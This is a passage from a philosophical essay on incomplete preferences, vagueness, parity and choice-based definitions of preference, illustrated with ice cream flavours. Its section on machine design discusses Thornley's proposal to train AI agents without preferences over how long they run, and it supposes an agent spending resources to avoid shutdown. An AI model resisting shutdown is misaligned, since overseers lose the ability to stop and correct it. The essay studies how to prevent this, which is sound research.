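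The most convincing counterexample to Broome's collapsing principle is about weight rather than value. It comes from Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), who agree with Broome in *The case for comparability* that there are no hard cases but reject his principle. In their example, workers are soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is definitely not heavier than the statue, and it is indeterminate whether the statue is heavier than the original bronze, so the collapsing principle implies that the statue is heavier. But the statue is definitely not heavier than the original bronze and the crown together, and it is indeterminate whether those two together are heavier than the statue, so the principle implies that they are. The statue would then have to include some of the crown but not all of it, which is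 absurd.

Herlitz and Andersson (2018) propose a weaker version of the principle to avoid the usual counterexamples. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009), instead describes a formal model of value that allows both vagueness and incommensurability. A similar combination seems natural for preferences. In the earlier example, the agent had no preference between the egg and the album until the egg came with more than $500. A real person probably wouldn't have a gap at $499 and a definite preference at $501. More plausibly, she would have a definite gap when the sums were small, and it would be indeterminate whether she preferred the egg with the money when they were close to $500. A collapsing principle for preferences would rule this out, which is another reason to doubt it.

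The vagueness explanation does not need the principle. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Luke Elson argues that vagueness explains most of the puzzling features of these comparisons, and that this shifts the burden of proof to those who posit something more. This claim is weaker than Broome's because it leaves open that some comparisons are vague and others have no answer.

### Whether every comparative is complete

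Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue from the way we talk for a principle they call Comparability, which is meant to hold for every comparative expression in ordinary language. It implies, for example, that if two things can be assessed for tastiness, one is at least as tasty as the other. The condition excludes things like the square root of two, which is not even as tasty as itself. "Tasty" must also keep the same meaning throughout.

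Their first argument starts from inferences that sound valid. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's is better, and if Alex had no more fun than Sam, that Sam had at least as much fun as Alex. But if the two papers could be incomparable, Taylor's might not be as good as Kyle's even though Kyle's isn't better. We don't reason this way about relations that obviously leave some pairs unranked. For example, we don't infer that a computer is part of a carburettor because the carburettor isn't part of the computer.

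A believer in incomparability could say that we assume Taylor's and Kyle's papers are comparable whenever we compare them. Dorr and colleagues reply that we can say "even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A−" without seeming to assume that the papers can be ranked. But they concede that the inference to "Taylor's paper is worse than Kyle's" sounds less compelling when it starts from "it is not the case that Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's", as we would expect if "isn't as good as" usually suggests "is worse than" without strictly meaning it. They suggest that speakers may instead use the longer phrase to reject the original remark as something one shouldn't assert. Still, the evidence is less one-sided than the first examples make it look.

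Their second argument is that incomparability has absurd consequences. It relies on a principle they call Strong Monotonicity, on which anything good is better than anything that isn't good. Suppose two careers as a clarinettist differ only by $10 in annual salary, and a career in law is incomparable with both. Now suppose the better-paid clarinet career is good and the other isn't. If the law career is good, it is better than the worse-paid clarinet career. If it isn't good, the better-paid clarinet career is better than it. Either way, the law career is comparable with one of them, which contradicts the first supposition. So if the law career is incomparable with both, the extra $10 can't make the difference between a clarinet career that is good and one that isn't.

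Anyone who accepts the original example has the same reason to expect a suitable law career at every salary. So we can repeatedly raise the clarinettist's pay by $10 without crossing from careers that aren't good to careers that are. Either every clarinet career is good or none is, and the reasoning extends to careers in general. Someone could avoid this conclusion by saying that no career is incomparable both with a career just above the line and with one just below it. But nothing about the trade-off between music and law changes at that line, and similar arguments would require further lines for "very good", "extremely good" and so on.

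*In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg 2025) replies to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity, and Dorr and colleagues note that Gustafsson had already rejected the principle for "good" because it conflicts with incomparability. In the set-of-utilities model, rejecting it allows one option to be good and another not, without the first being better. Suppose a flavour is good only if it scores at least 6 on both weighings. Mint, with 6 and 8, is good, while pistachio, with 10 and 5, isn't. But mint isn't better than pistachio, because it scores lower on the first weighing. This is consistent, but it is odd to say that mint is a good flavour and pistachio isn't, yet mint is no better.

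A subtler reply is that pistachio is a borderline case of a good flavour, since it reaches 6 on one weighing and not on the other. If one flavour is definitely good and another definitely isn't, the good one scores higher on both weighings, so it is better. Strong Monotonicity would then seem valid because it never fails when we can definitely assert its premises. Dorr and colleagues consider a similar proposal and object that it doesn't explain why conditional and general statements sound just as obvious. "Any healthy person is healthier than anyone who isn't healthy" seems true of borderline people too. The reply also makes "good" vague where the weighings disagree but gives "better" a definite answer there, and it is hard to see why the same disagreement would affect the two words so differently.

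Dorr and colleagues explain the small-improvement cases by saying that we are careless about vagueness. Philosophers who present such cases seldom assert outright that neither option is better, and instead say that there are no precise truths or that we may not be able to decide. Dorr and colleagues add that our standards may shift during the argument. The chair of a hiring committee can truly say that two candidates have equally good CVs, and it would be pedantic to object that one extra term of teaching would have improved one of them. Similarly, we may call pistachio and mint equally good by a rough standard and then use a finer one to say that chocolate chips improve the mint, but no single standard makes every premise of the argument true.

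Together, these arguments make vagueness a serious rival explanation for hard comparisons involving "better than" and "tastier than". But they depend on how English sentences sound, and a person's preferences might be structured differently from those sentences.

### From "likes more" to "prefers"

Even if one flavour must be tastier or the two equally tasty, it doesn't follow that anyone has a corresponding preference. Comparability applies to comparatives such as "more tasty than", and "prefers" isn't one. In *Consequences of comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021) link preference to the comparative "likes more": a person prefers X to Y exactly when she likes X more than Y, and is indifferent exactly when she likes them equally. So anyone who has some preferences about X and some about Y must either prefer one to the other or be indifferent between them. This would hold whether or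 not the person is rational.

They support the step by pointing out that "she likes the vanilla more than the chocolate, but she doesn't prefer it" sounds incoherent. They also observe that the natural way to say "I prefer tea to coffee" in Finnish is to say that you like tea more than coffee, and that Irish seems to have no word for "prefer" that isn't a comparative. They allow "wants more" in place of "likes more" where enjoyment isn't the issue.

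But because "likes more" is also transitive, the step implies that nobody could prefer X to Y and Y to Z without preferring X to Z. Most theorists think that irrational people do have such intransitive preferences. Dorr and colleagues accept the implication, and they advise anyone who finds complete preferences incredible to reject the step rather than Comparability. Rejecting the step does seem more promising. If preferring X to Y consists in judging that X is better, for example, someone could have a gap in her preferences even though Comparability is true of "better". She could judge that either one of two flavours is better or they are equally good, without judging which of these is the case.

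### What a fully informed agent would find

Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't discover. On their view, there is an exact number of hairs at which a man with a given arrangement of hair stops being bald. If "prefers" is vague in this way, one value of λ is correct. Suppose it is 0.55. The person's scores are then 7.9 for mint-chip, 7.75 for pistachio and 6.9 for mint, so he prefers mint-chip to pistachio and pistachio to mint, although he can't tell this by tasting them.

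An agent who knew every fact would know this ranking, so perfect information would reveal a complete set of preferences, and the reader who objected to the example of the egg and the album would be right. But besides knowing all about the options and introspecting carefully, the agent would have to know where the boundaries of "prefers" lie, and epistemicists think no human being can know that.

The argument by Dorr and colleagues assumes only that every statement is either true or not true, so it doesn't rely on epistemicism. They also argue that we can have preferences without being able to know them. People often wonder which of two cuisines they would prefer for dinner, and someone who can find no preference by introspection may still have one. This makes a hidden ranking possible, but it gives no reason to think that a particular person has one.

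On other views of vagueness, there is no fact about which admissible value of λ is correct. An agent who knew how rich and how fresh each flavour is, and how strongly each quality attracts him, would have nothing left to learn. It would still be true that he prefers pistachio, prefers mint or is indifferent, but that wouldn't help him choose. He could settle on a value of λ, but he would be forming a preference or deciding how to use a word, not discovering a preference he already had.

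This is easiest to see if vagueness belongs only to language. A person's state of mind could then be definite, and only the application of the word "prefers" to it would be unsettled. Dorr and colleagues make the corresponding point about degrees of belief. They add that if vagueness is the only problem, replacing a single number with a set of functions achieves little, because it will also be vague which functions belong to the set. The same problem arises for the weighings of ice cream, since nothing seems to fix an exact lowest or highest admissible value of λ.

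If there is no hidden fact about which the agent prefers, adding a dollar to the egg would usually leave it indeterminate whether the agent preferred the egg to the album. More information would not make the dollar settle the choice, so in this respect the agent would be like one with a preferential gap. The difference between indeterminacy and a gap can still matter for other questions, such as whether rational preferences must be transitive. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson (2016) argues that the standard argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, and succeeds if they must be complete but may be indeterminate.

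### Parity as a fourth relation

Chang rejects both vagueness and incomparability as explanations of hard cases. She thinks two items can be definitely on a par, and that this is as much a comparison as saying one is better. *Parity, Intransitivity, And A Context-Sensitive Degree Analysis of Gradablity* (Benbaji 2008) sets out Chang's main example, which applies the small-improvement argument to Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and if Mozart had written one more piece, he would have been slightly more creative than he was but still not more creative than Michelangelo.

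To show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity, Chang imagines a terrible sculptor called Talentlessi, who is obviously less creative than Mozart. We improve him a little at a time until he is as creative as Michelangelo. If a slight improvement never makes a comparable pair incomparable, the final sculptor is still comparable with Mozart, and so is Michelangelo. But the same reasoning would show that a bald man stays bald however many hairs he gains, since one hair never makes the difference. Anyone who thinks comparability can disappear gradually will therefore reject the premise about slight improvements.

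Chang distinguishes parity from vagueness by asking what would resolve the difficulty. If a man is a borderline case of baldness, we can decide to count him as bald, and no real question remains. If two careers are hard to compare, she thinks, arbitrarily calling one better would leave us wondering whether it really is better. People who disagree about the careers have a substantive disagreement, unlike people who draw the line for baldness in different places.

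Dorr and colleagues reply with a long series of careers, in which each seems neither better nor worse than the next but the last is far better than the first. Anyone who finds the neighbours hard to compare will also be reluctant to say that one of them is good and the next isn't. But if no two neighbours differ in this way, the last career is good only if the first is. This is a typical puzzle of vagueness, but deciding arbitrarily where good careers begin is no easier than deciding which of two neighbours is better. So a comparison can be vague even when we feel that a real question remains. We may feel this because careers matter to us more than the definition of baldness does. The feeling is much weaker when the choice is between pistachio and mint, so Chang's test gives less support to parity in that case.

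Benbaji tries to explain Chang's examples without adding a new relation. He points out that baldness depends on how the hairs are distributed as well as how many there are, so we can measure it on more than one scale. We can compare a man with himself yesterday by counting hairs, but counting won't settle how he compares with someone whose hair is distributed differently. Benbaji calls the relation between such remote cases "crude equality" and thinks creativity works in a similar way. His proposal resembles the suggestion that our standards shift between rough and fine comparisons.

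If Chang is right, an informed agent could learn that pistachio and mint are definitely on a par, which would be impossible if the comparison were vague or the flavours were incomparable. She thinks the agent could then take a corresponding attitude, distinct from preferring one flavour and from being indifferent. But the agent would still rank neither flavour at least as high as the other, so this attitude would be a preferential gap that perfect information had confirmed.

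## What follows if preference is defined by choice

Chang's informed agent has a particular attitude towards pistachio and mint, but someone watching at the counter would see only which flavour the agent buys. Economists have long inferred preferences from such choices. Lombardi (2007), in *Essays on behavioural economic theory*, traces this method, known as revealed preference theory, to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938.

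Preference can be defined by choice in several ways, and the definitions differ on whether an agent has a preferential gap. Suppose a customer has two ways of weighing the flavours, which rank pistachio differently against the mint flavours but both put mint with chocolate chips above plain mint. Whether her choices reveal a gap depends on which pattern of choice we call a preference.

### When every choice counts as a ranking

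Under the simplest definition, the forced-choice definition, an agent that chooses X when it could have had Y weakly prefers X to Y (X ≽ Y). An agent that has to choose between two options will take one of them, so at least one of X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X holds for every pair. Completeness is then true by definition, and no observation could count against it.

According to *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), most work in choice theory includes the assumption that agents have to choose in the definition of a choice rule. If agents may decline to choose, completeness can fail. An agent might choose X over Y, choose Y over Z, and take nothing when offered X and Z. It would then have a gap between X and Z even on the forced-choice definition.

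*Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* (Danan, 2005) points out that choices straightforwardly reveal weak preferences only if we assume that preferences are complete, since someone with a preferential gap also takes something when she has to. This is a problem for the common defence of completeness, mentioned by Blume and colleagues, that people do make choices in the end.

Savage made completeness true in a different way. As Blume and colleagues report, he used a relation that he read as "is not preferred to". Nobody can strictly prefer X to Y and Y to X, so for any pair, at least one option is not preferred to the other. This relation is therefore complete even for someone with gaps, though it may not be transitive. In the customer's case, mint-chip is not preferred to pistachio, and pistachio is not preferred to mint, but mint-chip is preferred to mint.

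The forced-choice definition has the same result. Over several weeks, the customer sometimes takes pistachio over mint and sometimes mint over pistachio, so she weakly prefers each to the other and counts as indifferent between them. The same is true of pistachio and mint-chip. But she always takes mint-chip over mint. Her preferences are complete, but her indifference isn't transitive, so no utility function represents them. Adopting this definition therefore doesn't save expected utility theory, which requires transitivity as well as completeness.

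A short record of her choices can hide the problem. Suppose we see each pair once, and she tosses a fair coin whenever her weighings disagree. If she takes pistachio both times, her choices fit the ranking pistachio, mint-chip, mint. If she takes pistachio over mint but mint-chip over pistachio, they fit mint-chip, pistachio, mint. If she never takes pistachio, they fit mint-chip, mint, pistachio. Her choices form a cycle only if she takes mint over pistachio and pistachio over mint-chip, which has a one in four chance. So three times out of four, an observer would attribute to her a complete and transitive ranking that she doesn't have.

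### Three days at the counter

On Thornley's definition, by contrast, an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would deterministically choose X over Y. It lacks a preference if and only if it would choose between them stochastically, taking X on some occasions and Y on others. Lacking a preference can then mean either indifference or a preferential gap, so we still need the sweetening test to tell them apart.

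He applies the definition to his own choices over three days:

- On Monday, the shop has no chocolate chips, and he chooses stochastically between pistachio and mint.
- On Tuesday, the chips have arrived, and he chooses stochastically between pistachio and mint-chip.
- On Wednesday, the pistachio has run out, and he deterministically chooses mint-chip over mint.

By the sweetening test, he has a preferential gap between pistachio and mint. Thornley thinks that the possibility of someone having such preferences is plausible on many definitions of preference and "undeniable" on his own definition.

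This behaviour is compatible with both definitions, which differ only in how they describe it. When an agent's choice varies, it has two weak preferences under the forced-choice definition. Under Thornley's, it has none, once the sweetening test has ruled out a tie. Both descriptions fit every observation, so observing the agent further couldn't show which is correct.

### Keeping what one already has

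A third definition is based on whether the agent would exchange one option for another. Bewley, whose rule for ranges of probabilities leaves some options unranked, also proposed a rule for choosing in such cases, under which the agent keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative. If agents follow this rule, refusing to swap in either direction shows a lack of preference.

Suppose someone gives the customer a pistachio ice cream and offers to exchange it for mint. She refuses, and she also refuses to exchange it for mint-chip. On another day she starts with mint, refuses pistachio, and accepts mint-chip. If she starts with mint-chip, she keeps it. Someone who was indifferent between pistachio and mint, and who preferred mint-chip to mint as the customer does, might also refuse to swap pistachio for mint, but she would swap it for mint-chip. The customer won't, so she has a preferential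 gap between pistachio and mint.

Exchanges can also measure a gap. With the earlier numbers, the owner of the Fabergé egg would trade it for the wedding album only if offered more than $400 as well, and the owner of the album would want more than $500 along with the egg.

This definition works only when the agent has a status quo to keep, and Thornley objects that some sets of options have no obvious one. A customer who arrives at an ice cream counter with nothing prefers any flavour to going without, so the rule requires her to buy an ice cream but doesn't determine which one.

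Agents have other reasons to keep what they have. Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, develop a theory that allows for a person's bias toward her current situation and contains the standard theory as a special case. To see how attachment could look like a preferential gap, suppose that someone values mint at 5, pistachio at 5.25 and mint-chip at 5.5, and adds 0.3 to whichever she is holding.

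| She holds | Value to her while she holds it | Offers she refuses | Offers she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pistachio | 5.55 | mint (5), mint-chip (5.5) | none |
| Mint | 5.3 | pistachio (5.25) | mint-chip (5.5) |
| Mint-chip | 5.8 | mint (5), pistachio (5.25) | none |

She behaves exactly like the customer with a gap, but a single number represents how much she values each flavour, and a small bonus for whichever one she already holds explains her refusals to swap. We could reply that she is really ranking "pistachio that I already hold" against "mint-chip that I don't", which are different options from the flavours themselves. In that case, her refusals don't show a gap between the flavours.

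The definition can also conflict with Thornley's. If someone always keeps what she has, she deterministically chooses pistachio over mint while she holds pistachio, which looks like a preference on Thornley's definition. When she holds mint, she appears to have the opposite preference. She lacks a preference on his definition only if we combine the two situations and treat the flavour she holds as one more thing that varies.

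### Sets of acceptable options

The fourth definition starts from C(S), the set of all options on a menu S that the agent is willing to choose, even though it will end up with only one. An observer might identify this set by asking, watching repeated choices, or letting people select several options at once, as in the experiment in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021).

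The standard consistency condition for such sets is the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose x and y are both on the menu S, and y is acceptable from S. If x is acceptable from some menu T that also contains y, then x must be acceptable from S too. As *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (2023) explains, a foundational result in economics is that an agent satisfies this axiom if and only if some complete and transitive ranking accounts for all its choices.

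The customer violates the axiom. She finds both flavours acceptable when the menu is pistachio and mint, or pistachio and mint-chip. From mint and mint-chip, she accepts only mint-chip. From all three, she accepts pistachio and mint-chip. The axiom requires her to accept mint from the full menu too, because she accepts pistachio there and accepted mint when pistachio was the alternative. She rejects mint because she could have the same thing with chocolate chips.

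Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, challenge the common belief in economics that preferences revealed by choice must be complete. They replace the standard axiom with the weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority, which changes "some" to "every". Suppose again that x is on the menu S. If, for every y in C(S), x is acceptable from a menu that contains y, then x must be in C(S). The menu can be different for each y.

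The customer satisfies this axiom. For mint to be acceptable on the full menu, she would have to accept it from some menu that includes pistachio and from some menu that includes mint-chip, but she never accepts it when mint-chip is available.

Lombardi explains that the weaker axiom fits a weaker reading of choice. An acceptable option is usually taken to be at least as good as everything else on the menu, but on Eliaz and Ok's reading, it is enough that nothing on the menu is better than it. Lombardi also shows that the standard axiom requires every acceptable option to beat every rejected one, whereas the weaker axiom requires only that each rejected option be beaten by at least one acceptable option. Mint can therefore be rejected because mint-chip beats it, even though pistachio doesn't.

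The customer would still violate the weaker axiom if she accepted mint from the full menu but rejected it when only mint and mint-chip were left, because removing the pistachio would have made the mint worse than the mint-chip. The axiom also rules out taking only X from X and Y, only Y from Y and Z, and only Z from X and Z, because whatever such a person accepts from all three, she has rejected in favour of one of the others.

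Eliaz and Ok separate indifference from indecision by looking at how the agent compares the two options with others, a method set out in Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*. The agent is indifferent between two options when it strictly prefers neither to the other, and every third option that is strictly better or strictly worse than one is also strictly better or strictly worse, respectively, than the other. If it has no strict preference but some third option compares differently with the two, it is indecisive between them. The customer strictly prefers mint-chip to mint but not to pistachio, and so is indecisive between pistachio and mint. This works like the sweetening test, except that the third option doesn't have to be a sweetened version of one of the two.

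The result therefore depends on which third options are available. Mint with raisins is worse than plain mint and worse than pistachio on both weighings. If it replaces the mint-chip, pistachio and mint compare in the same way with the only other flavour, so they count as tied. The customer's tastes are the same in both cases, but the gap shows up only when the third flavour is mint-chip.

Like the sweetening test, the method counts the coffee drinker as having a gap between one lump of sugar and two, although she can't taste the difference. Eliaz and Ok's theory assumes that preferences are transitive, so it can't describe her as indifferent between neighbouring cups. According to *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), theories usually relax either completeness or transitivity, but not both. A theory that relaxes both is coherent, but economists have not yet tested one against data.

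The four definitions give these results for the customer's choices among the three flavours:

| Definition | Pistachio and mint | Pistachio and mint-chip | Does she have a gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | tie | tie | No, but indifference is not transitive |
| Reliable choice (Thornley) | no preference | no preference | Yes |
| Keeping what one has | refuses to swap either way | refuses to swap either way | Yes, if she already has an ice cream |
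| Acceptable sets (Eliaz and Ok) | both acceptable | both acceptable | Yes |

On every definition, she prefers mint-chip to mint.

### A taste that keeps changing

Thornley's claim that gaps are undeniable on his definition is easy to misread. Suppose another customer always values mint at 5 and mint-chip at 5.5, but her value for pistachio changes from visit to visit and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. She always takes the flavour she values most at the time.

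| Value of pistachio | Her ranking, best first | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | mint-chip, mint, pistachio | 50% |
| Between 5 and 5.5 | mint-chip, pistachio, mint | 5% |
| Above 5.5 | pistachio, mint-chip, mint | 45% |

She takes pistachio over mint on half of her visits and over mint-chip on 45 per cent, and she always takes mint-chip over mint, as in Thornley's Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday example. Since she chooses stochastically between pistachio and each of the mint flavours, she has a gap on his definition. But she never has a gap in any more ordinary sense, because on every visit she knows exactly how much she values each flavour, and one utility function represents her preferences.

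The gap is also very wide. On Thornley's definition, she lacks a preference between pistachio and any flavour she steadily values at more than 0 and less than 10. Even if we improved the mint from 5 to 9, she would still choose pistachio on a tenth of her visits.

So the pattern is real, and Thornley is right that preferential gaps in his sense are possible. But the pattern can't show that anyone ever lacks a ranking. Thornley doesn't claim that it does, since he uses "preference" as a technical term and leaves open whether ordinary preference is more than behaviour. We would need other evidence to tell whether the ice cream case refutes completeness as a claim about people's minds.

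"Would choose" in his definition can also reasonably be read in two ways, depending on what we hold fixed. If we hold this customer's current taste fixed, she would deterministically choose one flavour, so she has complete preferences that change over time. If we let her taste vary, she would choose stochastically, so she has a gap.

Eliaz and Ok's method gives the same result as Thornley's definition if we learn what is acceptable to her by watching her over many visits. Ok and Tserenjigmid discuss the same pattern, with probabilities of one half, and think it much more reasonable to presume that the person is indecisive. But they list fluctuating tastes, mistakes and lapses of attention as explanations they don't study, and they treat their criteria as necessary but not sufficient for indecision. They prove that a large class of models, in which each option has a fixed utility plus a random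 disturbance, always produces choices that look as if they came from incomplete preferences.

Choices from larger menus would sometimes reveal a changing taste. In one of Ok and Tserenjigmid's examples, recast here with flavours, someone ranks lemon first, vanilla second and chocolate third on hot days, and reverses the order on cold days. She sometimes takes vanilla over lemon and sometimes takes it over chocolate, but she never takes it when all three are available. Her choices violate the weaker axiom, because someone who accepted every option that wasn't inferior to another would sometimes take vanilla from all three. A larger menu doesn't reveal the pistachio customer's changing taste, because from all three of her flavours she takes pistachio or mint-chip and never plain mint, just like the customer with a gap.

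Repeated choices on a single visit might help distinguish a gap from a changing taste. While the value of pistachio stays the same, the customer with a changing taste can't choose both mint over pistachio and pistachio over mint-chip, because pistachio would have to be worth less than 5 and more than 5.5. Someone who tosses a coin for every undecided pair would make both choices a quarter of the time. But if the value of pistachio changed before each choice, the customer with a changing taste would also make both, 22.5 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.45). And a person with a gap might pick a weighing at the start of each visit and stick to it to avoid looking foolish, and so never make both choices. The test can distinguish a coin-tosser from someone whose taste lasts for the whole visit, but not every gap from every complete ranking.

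The two customers differ more clearly when they are offered swaps, provided that the one with the gap follows Bewley's rule. She never exchanges pistachio for mint, whereas the customer with the changing taste does so whenever pistachio's value falls below 5. But someone else with a gap might swap on a whim, and then this difference would disappear too.

### Why the definition suits the design of machines

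Thornley adopts his definition to help design artificial agents that won't resist being shut down, and a changing taste matters much less for that purpose. He calls the life of such an agent a trajectory and proposes to train agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent could prefer earning more money for its user to earning less when the trajectories are equally long, but it would lack a preference about how long it runs.

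Using preferential gaps to keep an agent from resisting shutdown requires gaps that remain after improvements of any size. If the agent were indifferent between a shorter and a longer trajectory, a slight improvement to the longer one would make the agent prefer it, and the agent might then resist shutdown.

For an engineer who wants the machine to allow shutdown, it doesn't matter whether the machine has anything like a human preference. Thornley says he is interested only in behaviour and uses "preference" as shorthand for it. Designers can also train for a behavioural condition directly. He gives the example of a transitivity condition, under which an agent that deterministically chooses X over Y and Y over Z also deterministically chooses X over Z. He hopes that conditions this simple are easier to instil than the whole of what people want.

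A software agent also fits the definition better than a person does. To test whether a person chooses stochastically between the egg and the album, we would have to offer her the same choice many times, but she remembers her earlier choices and already owns whatever she took. An engineer can give a program the same choice a thousand times, restoring it to the same earlier state before each run.

However, an agent that follows a deterministic policy can have no gaps on this definition. A deterministic policy is a rule that always gives the same action in the same state. When such an agent is offered X and Y, it takes the same one every time, so it prefers that one. This is true for every pair, so the agent has no ties either. For example, an agent that always took the first of two identical pots of money would count as preferring the first.

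This matters because ordinary training can lead to such policies. Designers often train agents in Markov decision processes, where the agent can always observe its state and receives a numerical reward for each action. These problems always have a deterministic optimal policy. Thornley proposes giving the agent less reward if it keeps choosing trajectories of the same length, and preventing it from observing or remembering the lengths it chose before. The agent then earns more reward by varying its choices, and it can't vary them by following a fixed rotation.

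On this definition, a deterministic agent's choices could hide a gap of the kind found in the set-of-utilities model. Suppose a program contains both weighings of the ice creams and takes the alphabetically first option whenever they disagree. It always takes mint over pistachio, mint-chip over pistachio, and mint-chip over mint. On Thornley's definition, the program has the complete ranking mint-chip, mint, pistachio, even though it ranks mint above pistachio because of alphabetical order, not because of either weighing or any combination of them.

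An artificial agent whose value for a long life fluctuated, as the value of pistachio did, could still cause trouble. It would choose stochastically between long and short trajectories, as Thornley wants, but it might use resources to avoid shutdown whenever it valued a long life highly. Thornley argues, however, that stochastic choice implies the desired neutrality about shutdown only together with other conditions, and this agent would have to violate at least one of them. The violation would also show up in its behaviour, so the example is a reason to examine more of the agent's choices rather than to look for a mental state behind them.

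### The case for definitions based on choice, and its limits

These definitions are attractive mainly because other people can check what someone chooses, but not how two ice creams compare in her mind. She may describe the comparison badly or tell the shopkeeper what he wants to hear. Behavioural definitions also apply to firms and machines, whose introspective reports may be missing or hard to interpret. And they give content to claims about preference that might otherwise seem empty. Eliaz and Ok's method distinguishes indifference from indecision by what an agent accepts from various menus, so economists who distrust talk of minds can investigate the difference.

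These definitions can also guide judgments about welfare. When choices fit one of Ok and Tserenjigmid's models of indifference or indecision, a strict preference for X over Y means that the person never chooses Y when X is available. An official deciding for someone could then give her mint-chip instead of mint without asking for her reasons, but would have no such basis for choosing between pistachio and mint.

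But Thornley's definition concerns what an agent would choose, and we never observe most of those choices. A person typically chooses a career once, at a particular age and with particular offers. To know whether she would have chosen differently on another occasion, we need a theory about what influenced her, and that theory will probably mention her thoughts. A defender can reply that many respectable scientific terms also concern what would happen. We call a glass fragile without breaking it, because we have seen similar glasses break. This reply works well for ice cream, which people buy often, but less well for choices that people make only once.

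The best-known objection is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A customer who takes the green ice cream may think it is mint when it is pistachio. If we ignore her belief, we will conclude that she prefers pistachio. Someone might also choose stochastically between two identical tubs because her guesses about their contents keep changing, and this would look like a lack of preference between the flavours.

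Perfect information removes much of this problem. A textbook account of rational choice, *Rationality, Preferences and Utility Theory*, observes that when agents have complete knowledge, their beliefs match the facts, so we don't need to mention belief. If we ask only what a fully informed agent would choose, mistaken beliefs can't make its choices differ from its preferences. The objection is therefore weaker against a behavioural account of informed preferences than against one of ordinary preferences. But we can observe only ordinary choices, and to infer from them what the customer would choose if she knew which tub was which, we have to say what she believes now.

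Defining preference by choice runs into trouble with mistakes, which even someone who knows everything about the options can make. Ok and Tserenjigmid describe someone who chooses X over Y 99 per cent of the time. They find it more plausible that she strictly prefers X and occasionally slips, or is in an unusual mood, than that she is indifferent. Yet a single slip means she counts as indifferent on the forced-choice definition, and as lacking a preference on Thornley's.

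The obvious remedy is to require less than perfect reliability, for example by saying that an agent prefers X to Y if it chooses X at least 90 per cent of the time. This allows for the slips, but preference may then fail to be transitive. Suppose that an agent's complete ranking changes from day to day, with X above Y on 90 per cent of days and Y above Z on 90 per cent. If the exceptions fall on different days, Z may be above X on 20 per cent of days. The agent would then prefer X to Y and Y to Z but not X to Z. This can't happen with a threshold of 100 per cent.

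The choice of threshold also affects whether there are any gaps. If we lower it to just over one half, and count exactly one half as indifference, every pair falls into one of the three standard cases, and completeness is again true by definition. The customer with the changing taste would then prefer mint-chip to pistachio, because she takes it 55 per cent of the time, and would be indifferent between pistachio and mint. Ok and Tserenjigmid describe one case where a rule like this makes sense. A person who knows what she likes best may occasionally try something else out of curiosity, so her choices vary even though she has no gap, and the most frequent ones reveal her preferences. But the rule gives equally definite results for someone who tosses a slightly biased coin because she has no idea which option she prefers.

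Another remedy is to exclude mistakes by counting only the choices an agent would make when it was attentive and acting as it meant to. This comes closer to what we usually mean by preference. But to call a choice a mistake, we need some standard that it failed to meet. If the customer points at the pistachio, groans and asks for the mint instead, a behavioural definition can use her second request, since that is also behaviour. If she says nothing and eats the pistachio, her choice may be a mistake only because she had wanted the mint.

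## What follows if preference is a state of mind

If the customer wanted the mint even as she ate the pistachio, her preference was a state of mind rather than a choice. Philosophers and economists disagree about which state of mind a preference is, and the answer determines what would count as a preferential gap.

| Preferring X to Y is | A gap would be | Does the definition exclude gaps? |
|---|---|---|
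| ranking X higher in the light of everything the agent thinks relevant | considering everything and reaching no overall ranking | No |
| judging that X is better for oneself | not judging either one better for oneself, or the two equally good | No |
| desiring X more strongly | having two desires of which neither is stronger, though they aren't equally strong | Yes, if strength is a single quantity |
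| being in an inner state that explains choosing X over Y | having no inner state that ranks the two | No |

### Which state of mind?

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defines preference as an overall ranking of options. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023), he argues that economists' practice commits them to this definition, even when they claim to study only choices. Preferring differs from wanting, since someone can want two things without ranking them. The ranking depends on how the agent understands the options, even if she is mistaken, and reflects everything she considers relevant, including her moral commitments. Completeness is an axiom of the standard theory, but Hausman thinks the axioms describe an idealised chooser and don't define preference. "Incomplete preferences are still preferences," he writes. He doubts that anyone could rank every pair of options, though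 a car buyer with a shortlist may come close.

In another of Hausman's examples, whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on how much he ate at dinner, whether he is on a diet, and whether the ice cream might drip on his suit. So under the standard theory, Jack must rank complete descriptions of the situation, not just numbers of scoops. This explains away some apparent gaps. Someone who can't say whether she prefers pistachio or mint may be thinking of several occasions at once, and may have a preference for each. But every added detail multiplies the options, which makes a complete ranking harder to achieve.

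Hausman rejects the narrower definition, on which preferring X means judging that X is better for oneself. In his example, Abigail wants the Republicans to win back the Senate, although she is convinced that the result won't affect her own interests. On the narrower definition she is indifferent, and would prefer a Democratic win if she were paid a dollar for it. The definition can also produce gaps that disappear when a person considers everything that matters to her. A woman with two job offers may be unable to judge which is better for her, but still firmly prefer one because it is better for her children.

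The definition based on desire comes closest to excluding gaps. If a single number measures the strength of each desire, then either one desire is stronger than the other or the two are equally strong. But strength of desire may not be a single quantity. The customer might daydream about pistachio more often, yet be more disappointed when the mint runs out. If both facts bear on how strongly she desires each flavour, and nothing fixes how much each fact counts, she could still have a gap.

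On the remaining definition, a preference is whatever inner state explains the agent's choices. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) compares preferences to electrons, which nobody can see but which physicists believe in because they explain what we do see. Whether people have gaps then depends on which theory best explains their choices. A theory with complete rankings and random errors might do this better or worse than a theory with gaps.

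### Mandler's argument about completeness and transitivity

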